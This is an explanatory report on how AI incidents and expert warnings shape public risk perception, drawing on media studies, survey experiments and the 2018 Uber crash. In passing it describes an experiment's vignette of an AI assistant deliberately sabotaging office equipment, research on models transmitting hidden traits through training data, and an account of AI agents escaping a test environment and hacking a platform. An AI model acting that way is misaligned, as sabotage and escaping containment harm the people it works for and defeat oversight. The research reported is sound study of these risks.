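*Social amplification of risk*, a separate analysis of 128 hazard events, examined how physical consequences, media coverage and public perceptions contributed to the events' social and economic impacts. It concluded that social processes substantially shape those impacts, and that amplification varies systematically with the hazard's characteristics. Renn and colleagues studied the same question in 1992 by relating physical harm, press coverage, perception, public response and wider impact across many events.

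If public reactions to accidents vary systematically, they can in principle be predicted. But comparing events can't easily separate cause from effect, because news coverage may both create fear and follow it. A collection of known hazard events is also likely to leave out the hazards that drew the least attention relative to their danger, because few people will have recorded them.

Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, criticise researchers for usually tracking the coverage of one famous scare, which can make any event look exceptional. Their own study used 271,854 articles about all kinds of risk, published by 17 American national news outlets between 2000 and 2021. They used a computer to sort the articles into topics by which words occurred together, then removed seasonal patterns and long-term trends and searched for unusual bursts of coverage.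 To count as a "signal event", a story needed at least two days of exceptional coverage within 30 days, with at least 15 articles on each.

Only 14 events qualified, and they made up about 3% of the articles. They included Hurricane Katrina, the financial crisis, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx because of its side effects. Events stayed in the news for an average of 40 days, with a range of two to 169. The only technology event was the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, which brought reports of poor risk assessment at NASA. Large data breaches at companies such as Yahoo! and Equifax received only moderate coverage. This fits the idea that people pay less attention to harm spread thinly over millions of victims, though a shuttle disaster differs from a data breach in many other ways.

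Coverage of two crises spread far beyond its original subject. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, reports about air safety grew into years of coverage of terrorism and war. COVID-19 began as health news and came to dominate reporting on business, schools and sport. It also pushed other issues out of the news, including the opioid crisis and women's health. Bryce and colleagues describe this crowding out as a form of attenuation, which can happen even when a hazard is as dangerous as before and nobody has played it down.

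The study by Bryce and colleagues can identify which stories grew unusually large. It did not compare coverage with deaths or damage, so it cannot show whether the coverage exaggerated the danger. COVID-19 and the Iraq War, for example, would have deserved enormous coverage by almost any standard. The study also did not measure what readers thought, so it cannot show whether the coverage made anyone more afraid.

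### Is there a true risk to amplify?

The word "amplification" suggests that a risk has a correct size and that society exaggerates it. The James Hutton Institute asks whether an amplified risk is "louder or riskier", meaning whether the coverage is out of proportion or the danger itself has grown. The original examples include both. The cheese scare was louder, because people avoided producers that had no part in the recall. Restarting reactors more often increased the actual danger.

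Kasperson and colleagues had tried to avoid this objection by denying that there is a "true" risk that society distorts. In their view, lost trust and ruined businesses are consequences of an accident just as injuries are, so a public reaction can correct a technical estimate that was too narrow. But they also warned that attenuation leads people to underestimate risks, which is possible only if those risks have a true level.

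*The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) also starts from events that technical experts consider relatively minor but that cause strong public concern. This suggests defining amplification as the gap between public reaction and expert assessment, regardless of who turns out to be right. The definition works for low-level radiation but less well for AI, because panels of AI experts give such different estimates that the gap depends on which panel one chooses.

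Public reaction to a particular incident is better compared with the direct damage, which investigators can often measure by counting injuries, stolen money or affected computers. A reaction larger than the damage isn't necessarily a mistake, since a harmless accident may be a genuine warning.

### Does the framework predict anything?

The amplification framework can explain any reaction to an accident afterwards, because journalists can be said to have amplified the signal if the public panics or attenuated it if the public is unconcerned. Bryce and colleagues report that researchers have complained of a lack of clear criteria for deciding whether amplification has happened. Amplification is also a metaphor, as implied by the title of Rayner's *Muddling Through Metaphors to Maturity* (1988), a commentary in the same issue as the original article, and a metaphor by itself doesn't rule out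 any reaction. *Cultural Theory and Risk*, a review, raises doubts about whether the framework can reconcile the competing theories it tries to combine.

The framework's creators never claimed to have a finished theory, and in 1988 they left open whether it would ever be possible to predict specific public responses. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, described it as an umbrella under which researchers could integrate social, psychological and cultural theories of risk. This is a fair answer to anyone who expected a single law of public alarm, but it means that observations can't show the framework itself to be false, only the specific claims within it, such as the claim that unfamiliar accidents have higher signal value.

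### After the mass media

Critics also object that the framework was designed for newspapers and television. The 1988 article did cover letters, telephone calls and conversations, and it treated everyone who receives a message as a possible amplifier, which describes social media fairly well. But the article acknowledged that little was known about informal networks, and most later research focused on the news.

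That focus can miss a great deal. Jagiello and Hills report that Twitter posts about Ebola rose from 100 to 6,000 a minute after doctors diagnosed the first case in the United States, and that many soon included false claims about how it spreads. Yet Ebola was not one of the 14 signal events in the study of American news. A researcher who looked only at national newspapers might therefore leave out what would look like a classic case of amplification on Twitter.

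Concern can also build up without a single triggering event. The Communication Initiative describes research that drew on a decade of monitoring media and social media and found "new forms" of amplification in the spread of questions and rumours about vaccines. The framework can cover these cases by adding new stations and channels. But each addition makes it harder to say what evidence would count against the framework, so researchers testing it have to state in advance what should happen and where they will look.

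### Six predictions for AI incidents

The following predictions apply the framework to AI. In each, "damage" means direct harm that investigators can count, such as deaths, injuries, financial losses or the number of people affected.

1. **An unfamiliar failure of control draws more reaction than its damage suggests.** If an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in a way that people haven't seen before, it should cause more coverage and concern than a familiar crime, such as fraud, that uses AI and does more damage. The prediction is false if reactions simply follow the damage.

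2. **People pay too little attention to diffuse harms.** Biased decisions or small losses of privacy, spread over many people and without one dramatic event, should draw less coverage and concern than a single striking incident that does less total damage. The prediction is false if they draw as much.

3. **Heavy coverage increases worry, even when it is balanced.** Polls that repeat the same question should find more worry after a heavily covered incident than before it, with a larger increase among people who heard about it. The prediction is false if worry stays level or rises equally among people who heard nothing.

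4. **Blame and distrust prolong attention.** When two incidents do similar damage, the one that a company concealed, denied or reported late should stay in the news longer. The prediction is false if the company's conduct makes no difference.

5. **Reactions spread to unrelated systems.** After one AI system fails, people should trust other companies' systems less, including systems built for different purposes, and want stricter rules for them. The prediction is false if the reaction stays with the system or company responsible.

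6. **Later corrections repair the facts more than the worry.** When accurate, balanced information arrives after an alarming first report, people should make fewer factual mistakes but remain more worried than they were before the incident. The prediction is false if their worry returns to its earlier level soon after the correction.

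## Does one AI failure turn people against other AI systems?

The social amplification framework predicts that when one AI system fails, people will also lose trust in systems that were not involved. If so, careless developers' mistakes will also harm careful developers, a ripple effect much like the fall in cheese sales after the Swiss recall. Experiments mostly support the prediction when the other systems do similar work, or when researchers ask about AI in general. There is much less evidence that a failure damages trust in a particular product with a different purpose.

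### From Arkansas to Kentucky

Algorithmic transference is people's tendency to generalise from one AI system's failure to other AI systems more than they generalise from one person's failure to other people. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) introduced the term in *Algorithmic Transference*, which reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants in total. They preregistered all 13, recording their predictions and methods before collecting data.

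In one experiment, 205 Americans read a news article about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy. In 2016, Arkansas cut her home care from 56 hours a week to 32 without explanation. An algorithm had made the decision, but the researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that a person had. Participants who had read about the algorithm then rated how likely an algorithm used by Kentucky was to miscalculate disability benefits, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). Those who had read about a person rated how likely a person employed by Kentucky was to make the same mistake.

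The average rating was 5.32 for Kentucky's algorithm and 4.84 for Kentucky's human employee, a modest gap. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random participant from the algorithm group would give a higher rating than one from the human employee group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the type of decision-maker made no difference.

Longoni and colleagues found similar gaps in a nationally representative sample of Americans, among people who worked or had trained in computing, and for other tasks such as detecting fraud. Across the 12 experiments in the main article, the gap ranged from 0.46 to 1.00 points.

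None of these experiments included a group that read about no failure, so they can't show how much either failure changed people's ratings. Suppose that people in such a group would have rated Kentucky's algorithm at 5.0 and its employee at 4.5. Reading about Tammy Dobbs would then have raised the ratings by 0.32 and 0.34 points, so the algorithm's failure would have had no more effect than the person's. In some experiments, Longoni and colleagues told everyone that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are wrong on average, and the gap in ratings remained. That makes it less likely that the gap came from existing beliefs about error rates, but participants could still have believed that algorithms made more of those errors than people did.

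The same problem affects three experiments on whether people would apply for public services. Participants read about a failed algorithm or a failed person, then imagined that they needed help and that their own state used an algorithm or a person for the same job. The algorithm groups were more reluctant to apply, by 0.52 to 1.04 points on a seven-point scale. But expecting their own state's algorithm to make mistakes accounted for only about 24% to 30% of this extra reluctance. Much of the rest could come from an existing dislike of dealing with algorithms.

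### Do all algorithms look alike?

Longoni and colleagues explain transference with an idea from social psychology. People tend to see an outgroup, meaning a group they don't belong to, as more uniform than their own group. Since AI systems are an outgroup for all humans, one algorithm's mistake seems to reflect on algorithms in general, whereas a clerk's mistake seems to reflect only on that clerk.

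To test this, the researchers asked 502 people how similar the algorithms doing such work around the country were, or how similar the people doing it were. The average rating was 5.60 out of 7 for algorithms and 4.46 for people. Perceived similarity statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected failure. But participants rated similarity after predicting failure, so some may have called algorithms alike to justify their predictions.

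Another experiment avoids this problem by changing what people believed about similarity. Some participants read that states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common. This lowered the expected failure of another state's algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person described in a similar way. This drop is also the best evidence that the gap isn't just a general dislike of algorithms, because a general dislike should have remained after people read the message.

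Perceived similarity clearly matters, but it is less clear that outgroup thinking produces it. In a survey of 300 people, participants rated how far algorithms belonged to the same group as themselves at an average of 1.86 out of 7, compared with 5.34 for humans. Most people would presumably rate a dishwasher low too, without any social prejudice, so the low rating for algorithms may not reflect outgroup thinking.

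Inexperience could produce much the same pattern. In a standard model of learning, which Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) describe in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, a person's belief works like a tally of past successes and failures. Suppose someone thinks that 20% of AI systems are badly flawed, and this belief carries the weight of ten systems, two of them flawed. One more flawed system raises the estimate to

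3 / 11 ≈ 27%

If the same person thinks that 20% of clerks are careless, and this belief carries the weight of 1,000 clerks, one more careless clerk raises the estimate to

201 / 1,001 ≈ 20.1%

The estimate for AI rises about 90 times as much, although the person has applied the same rule to both groups. People who scored well on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms showed as much transference as those who scored badly, which is evidence against this explanation. But people can know what an algorithm is without having dealt with many of them, and Longoni and colleagues acknowledge that their test did not cover everyday experience with products such as Siri.

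Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a third explanation in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*. In four experiments in different settings, they also found that people generalised AI errors more broadly than comparable human errors. They attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. That belief explains why people would expect the same system to fail again. To expect a different system to fail, people would probably also have to think the two are alike.

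### What weakens transference

Telling people that algorithms differ almost removed the gap, as described above. The gap also depended on how comfortable people were with new technology. Longoni and colleagues measured discomfort on a scale from 1 to 5 and found a reliable gap only among people who scored above about 3.2. The average score was 3.41, so this group included people with average discomfort.

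Human oversight also removed the gap. After reading that Michigan's algorithm had miscalculated most disability benefits, participants rated the expected failure of an Ohio algorithm at an average of 5.39 if it would decide alone and 4.30 if it would only assist a person who made the final decision. The second rating was slightly below the 4.60 average in the group that read about human officials in both states.

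Longoni and colleagues conclude that oversight prevents transference. But participants may have thought just as badly of Ohio's algorithm and expected fewer wrong payments only because a person would catch its mistakes. The description also called the arrangement "augmented intelligence", which sounds like an improvement.

### The AI double standard

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) studied what happens when an AI system seems to do wrong on purpose, unlike a benefits algorithm, which makes errors without meaning any harm. In the first experiment, 720 American participants read about an office assistant, which was a chatbot for some and a human for others.

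In the immoral version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software onto company equipment so that it has an excuse for falling behind. The damage disrupts everyone's work, and managers scold many employees for poor performance. In the neutral version, the assistant follows standard procedure to download software it needs, and nothing goes wrong. The neutral version gives this design a proper baseline, which the benefits experiments lacked.

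On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much), participants then rated how likely the assistant was to behave badly in various ways, such as breaking the law against orders. They also answered the same questions about either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants in general.

In the second experiment, which had 684 new participants, the assistant was named Ezal and described as either "a smart artificial assistant" or a human assistant. All participants rated Ezal, AIs in general and humans in general. The table shows the average ratings for immoral behaviour.

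| Story | Rating of | After neutral act | After immoral act | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed chatbot | that chatbot | 2.63 | 4.53 | 1.90 |
| Unnamed chatbot | chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Unnamed human | that person | 2.67 | 5.30 | 2.63 |
| Unnamed human | human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| Ezal, an AI | Ezal | 2.38 | 5.17 | 2.79 |
| Ezal, an AI | AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
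| Ezal, a human | Ezal | 2.70 | 5.58 | 2.88 |
| Ezal, a human | humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

One immoral AI made people think worse of AIs in general, while one immoral human hardly affected their opinion of humanity. People also showed less moral concern for AIs after one committed sabotage. Their agreement with statements such as that AIs deserve respect fell from 4.28 to 3.65. The fall for humans, from 6.59 to 6.34, was smaller and could be due to chance.

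This asymmetry in how far opinions moved is the double standard that Manoli and colleagues named their article after. Even after reading about the sabotage, though, participants rated AIs in general lower than humans for immoral behaviour (3.61 versus 4.15).

The experiment with unnamed assistants found no reliable double standard. The rise was larger for chatbot assistants (1.19) than for human ones (0.82), but a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if there were no real difference. The result is in the same direction as the work of Longoni and colleagues but does not confirm it. The article is also inconsistent about the individual assistants, as the rise is larger for the human in its averages but larger for the chatbot in its text.

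Manoli and colleagues changed three things between the experiments: they named the assistant, widened the groups from assistants to all AIs and all humans, and had everyone rate both groups. Any of these changes could have produced the double standard. The wider groups seem the most likely cause, because "humans in general" includes everyone the participants have ever met, and a story about one office worker shouldn't change anyone's opinion of them all. A fairer test would compare all AIs with a human group that people know equally little about.

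### Chatbots, agents and named companies

The imaginary chatbot and Ezal are the closest these experiments come to the AI agents now in use, and neither belonged to a real company. *Digital Companionship* (2025) calls for research on how people's views of ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot, carry over to other AI systems. In *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, De Freitas (2025) warns companies that customers lose trust in other AI systems after one fails, and cites an accident involving a Cruise self-driving car as an example of firms mishandling failures.

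Longoni and colleagues described the same miscalculation of unemployment benefits as the fault of an algorithm, a person or a brand, and asked participants how likely another of the same kind was to fail. The average ratings were 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. Participants thought that people had made most of the decisions behind the brand's failure. If that is why they generalized less from it, an AI company's scandal may do less damage to its competitors when the public blames the company's managers rather than its model.

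In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) designed an experiment on unrelated algorithms, which is closer to what the amplification framework predicts. According to Biswas and colleagues, this line of work found that people who saw one algorithm perform badly were less willing to use others that did different tasks. The proposed explanation is that people lose confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together.

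Biswas and colleagues studied how people's beliefs about an AI system carry over from one task to another. Their 240 participants used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and it was more accurate at some tasks than others. Participants who rated its accuracy ten points higher at the end of one task typically expected it to be three or four points more accurate at the start of the next. Good impressions carried over as well as bad ones, so using an AI system successfully may protect its reputation in other tasks.

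This evidence supports the prediction that distrust spreads, at least in part. The framework also predicts that people will want stricter rules for unrelated systems, but these experiments did not test that.

### When is it reasonable to generalise?

Longoni and colleagues say their participants overgeneralised, but their results can't establish that. To judge whether people overreacted, we would need to know how much an algorithm's failure in Arkansas should change a sensible person's opinion of one in Kentucky. Both algorithms calculate disability benefits, and as far as participants knew, the same supplier could have made both. Longoni and colleagues argue that such systems are unlikely to be similar, because government agencies use various contractors or build their own. That is a good reason to correct people's beliefs about how similar the systems are, but participants who didn't know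 this could still have reasoned well from what they knew.

Generalising makes sense to the extent that two systems could fail for the same reason. Imagine two employers that screen job applications with tools from different vendors, both built on the same language model. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model has learned to mark down people who took time off to raise children. If it has, each tool has a 90% chance of being biased in this way. If it hasn't, each still has a 5% chance, because a vendor can introduce the bias independently. The chance that any one tool is biased is

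0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22

Now an auditor finds the bias in the first employer's tool. The chance that the shared model is to blame rises from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.9) / 0.22 ≈ 0.82

and the chance that the other employer's tool is biased rises to

0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.05 ≈ 0.75

An applicant who had never heard of the second vendor would be right to become much more suspicious of it.

Compare a welfare algorithm that cuts people's care hours with a chatbot that answers questions about train times. They share no code, data or supplier, but both could suffer from lax testing across the whole industry. Suppose there is a 20% chance that testing is lax, in which case each system has a 30% chance of a serious fault, and that otherwise the chance is 20%. Each system again starts with a 22% chance of a fault. When the welfare algorithm turns out to be faulty, the chance that testing is lax rises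 to

(0.2 × 0.3) / 0.22 ≈ 0.27

and the chance that the chatbot is faulty rises to

0.27 × 0.3 + 0.73 × 0.2 ≈ 0.227

This is an increase of less than one percentage point. Anyone who stops using the chatbot because of the welfare scandal has overreacted, unless they had much stronger reasons to suspect the whole industry.

AI systems sold under different brand names can fail in similar ways. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* describes research led by Rishi Bommasani that examined groups of models together and found patterns of failure that don't show up when looking at a single model. The blog post *We're All Wrong in the Same Places* reports on a comparison of more than 350 models. When they failed, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and the best models agreed most.

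Flaws can also pass from one model to another through training. Brodsky's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* describes research by the AI company Anthropic, UC Berkeley and the research group Truthful AI, which found that language models can pick up traits from other models through data that seems unrelated to those traits. In one experiment, described in Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, a model trained this way named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for models trained on data from a neutral one. The same process could transfer more harmful traits.

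People who think all chatbots are alike may be closer to the truth than people who think all algorithms are alike, because different chatbots can share a model. Telling the public that AI systems have little in common would reduce transference in both cases, but it would falsely reassure people about products that share a model.

### How long does the distrust last?

The experiments on failed algorithms and immoral assistants can't settle this question, because participants gave their ratings right after reading a short description, when the wrongdoing was fresh in their minds and they had little else to go on. Manoli and colleagues suggest testing people again weeks or months later, and in real settings such as a university course.

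Everyday use should matter more as time passes. Someone who reads about a benefits scandal may ask a chatbot thirty questions within the week and get mostly good answers. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants changed their beliefs in response to the AI's performance, but only about half as much as the evidence justified. If people learn at a similar rate outside the laboratory, good experiences would slowly repair a bad first impression.

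## Do expert warnings raise worry, and do they crowd out other concerns?

In the amplification framework, an expert's warning can alarm people even when no accident has happened. Two researchers applied the framework to Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 and concluded that experts' public statements, rather than actual disasters, had done most to shape how people saw AI's risks. In their data, the risks people associated with AI were mostly existential, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and this association became popular around the end of 2014. That December, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end mankind.

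The timing is consistent with expert warnings raising worry, but tweets are weak evidence of what people who don't tweet think. Experts also had little competition for public attention, since few AI accidents before 2018 were dramatic enough to make headlines. To find out whether a warning changes anyone's mind, researchers have to show it to some people and not to others.

### How far one warning moves people

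Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the texts from real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ in content rather than tone.

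Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. The catastrophe headlines raised the rating for existential harm by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, on a scale from 1 to 5. Hoes and Gilardi also used a scale from 1 to 10 in June, where the rise was 0.31 points and could be due to chance. Five alarming headlines raised the rating by at most 7% of the scale's range. In the June experiment, participants still considered existential harm less likely than present harms or benefits.

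A whole article can also raise perceived risk. Johanna, in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Three groups each read a frightening, hopeful or mixed article about catastrophic risks from AI, and a fourth was the control. The frightening article raised perceived existential risk the most, and 9% of its readers called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. But people also found it less credible, which limited its effect. Johanna cautions that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

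Arguments alone seem to raise worry less. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (Grace, 2024) describes a poll in which Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or substantially disempower humanity, before and after reading a short argument. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. About 20% of people raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, so some of the movement was probably noise from people failing to repeat their first answer. In an earlier round with 40 people, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate and seven raised it. The sample was tiny, but the result suggests that printing a warning next to its rebuttals could reassure people.

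The largest rise came from news items and videos. In *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, Georgiadis (2023) asked 500 people to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after they read or watched one. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles. The study had no control group, so some participants may have raised their answers because they guessed its purpose.

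### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could drive humanity extinct. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, before the audience asked questions.

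The anonymous survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that nobody outside the companies did much to hold them back. People chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoints to calculate averages. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys and could be matched. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, though a median can move up a whole range when only a few people change their answers. Of the 89, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one.

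The largest shifts were among people who had heard little about the subject before.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

All the groups started from similar estimates, so greater initial worry doesn't explain why the experts' estimates held steady. Perhaps the experts had heard the arguments before, or, as Kestin and Soares suggest, were better able to engage with the counterarguments. Two of the ten experts account for the fall in their group's average, and all ten had classified themselves as experts.

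A larger survey also found little change in experts' concern after they read warnings. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who study or work on AI and randomly gave them one of four texts. Three warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the rise could have been due to chance. Only 87 people reached that part of the survey, about 22 per text, so Field could easily have missed a small effect.

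The Harvard audience was very unusual. Its members had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and before the talk they put the risk at 50.5% on average. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about unrestrained companies, gave a median of 5%. A speaker might raise a sceptical audience's estimates more than this one's, because they start lower, or less, because a sceptical audience distrusts the message.

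There was also no control group, such as people who heard an unrelated lecture and answered the same questions twice. Random changes of mind should have produced about as many falls as rises, so they can't explain 29 rises against six falls. The speaker was also one of the two researchers who reported the results. The event probably did raise worry among newcomers, since the experiments with control groups found changes in the same direction, but part of the six-point rise could reflect a wish to agree with the speaker, even though the poll was anonymous.

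### What repetition might do

Every one of these studies measured opinion soon after people had read, watched or heard something. Georgiadis cites earlier research in which about half of such an effect persisted, and that figure leaves the long-run result wide open. Suppose each warning raises someone's estimate by six points. If half of the accumulated rise fades before the next warning, the total can never exceed 12 points, however many warnings follow. If instead half of each rise is permanent, the tenth warning leaves the person 33 points above where they started:

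9 × 3 + 6 = 33

A third possibility is that people get used to warnings and stop responding, as the experts at Harvard may have done. An experiment with a single warning gives the same result in all three cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to send warnings to a random half of a panel for months and keep surveying both halves.

More Americans now name AI as a possible cause of human extinction. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports repeated surveys of about 300 Americans, who listed three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. The share who listed AI, unprompted, rose from 7% in December 2022 to 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, in 2026. But AI also became far more capable in those years, and serious incidents occurred. The organisation suspects that these contributed to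 the latest rise. The effect of real-world warnings is hard to separate from the effect of such developments. For example, the warnings and resignations of September 2026 came soon after a summer of incidents.

It may also matter who gives the warning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which American participants heard that the heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the next round, the consultancy replaced the warnings with an account of OpenAI's agents escaping a test environment and hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and participants began to find catastrophic risks plausible. The groups were small, and the consultancy had also rewritten other parts of the script. Still,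 the results are a reason to doubt that experts will always matter more than events, as they seemed to on Twitter before 2018.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics object to warnings about extinction even if the warnings work. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, other researchers complained that it focused on speculative dangers and neglected harms AI was already causing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial from the same year urging people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Britain's House of Lords also said that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

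Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this claim. If it were true of ordinary people, those who read the catastrophe headlines should have rated present harms as less serious than the control group did. The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed those ratings.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 |
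| AI's capability of causing them | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 |
| AI's capability of causing them | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occurred | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 |
| Impact if they occurred | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction from a distraction effect, but only the first is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would seem to be confirmed by chance even if all were false.

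The fall of 0.42 points in May is the only sign of distraction, and it narrowly missed the corrected threshold for significance. It didn't reappear in June, when many more people answered the same question. The published significance level for June implies that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. Half of the participants in May were British and everyone in June was American, so there could be an effect confined to Britain, but chance seems a more likely explanation.

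Warnings of catastrophe therefore don't seem to make people care less about present harms. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had argued that such warnings distract from those harms, but he changed his mind more than a year before the experiments appeared. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes his admission that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument".

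Narayanan separates this claim about individual opinion from a second one, about the campaigners who influence policy. A minister with one bill to pass may have to choose between two concerns, even if members of the public can hold both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Narayanan thinks the second claim is no better supported than the first, because campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. This is one observer's reading, and people who lost an argument over funding might disagree.

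One version of the claim is that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment and so draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT's success increased investment, and the faster development that followed increased fears of extinction. Even if talk of extinction did attract investment, that wouldn't show that people neglected present harms as a result.

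Campaigners against extinction risk used to have the opposite fear, that talking about jobs or surveillance would push their own cause out of legislation, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The main results from Hoes and Gilardi don't settle this, because they concern the effect of catastrophe headlines. But in message tests with 1,063 people, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and existential risk the least.

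### Is worry in fixed supply?

The distraction argument resembles the "finite pool of worry", an idea from climate change research that people have limited emotional resources, so more worry about one threat leaves less for others. COVID-19 was a severe test of this idea. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants considered climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19.

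Other results support the idea that one worry can crowd out another. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review, cites evidence that people worried less about the climate, discussed it less online and paid less attention to news about it during the pandemic, and that climate worry also falls during armed conflicts, but it calls the evidence mixed. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes a rival hypothesis that worry about one threat may spill over and increase worry about others.

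The evidence on how people feel about AI fits spillover better than a fixed supply of worry. In February 2024, headlines about extinction slightly raised ratings of AI's capacity for everyday harm, and in the Pew survey the Americans who were most alarmed about one harm from AI tended to be alarmed about all of them. The affect heuristic would also predict spillover, since a warning that makes people feel worse about AI should make all its risks seem larger.

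The assumption that one concern crowds out others is more plausible for attention than for worry. A front page has room for only a few stories and a parliamentary committee has limited time, and COVID-19 did push the opioid crisis and other issues out of American news. Researchers could test whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms by checking if coverage, research grants and hearings on biased or faulty systems fall after a wave of warnings.

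## Have real AI incidents moved public opinion as predicted?

AI incidents have changed government action more clearly than public opinion. Governments suspended tests, opened inquiries and sued, sometimes after incidents that caused little measurable damage. But Americans' general opinion of AI hardly changed between polls that asked the same question before and after the incidents and warnings of 2026. Most of the recent decline in opinion had happened earlier.

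Four cases supply much of the evidence. All of them became famous, and anyone who studies famous incidents will find that incidents attract attention.

### A death in Arizona

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the employee behind the wheel, who was there to take over if necessary, was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian.

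The Uber crash in Arizona was the first time a self-driving test car had killed a pedestrian, and both safeguards, the software and the human backup, had failed. News organisations around the world covered it. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in the state, Uber stopped them elsewhere, and Toyota paused its own, although it had no part in the crash. Ordinary traffic killed more than 6,000 pedestrians in the United States that year without any comparable reaction.

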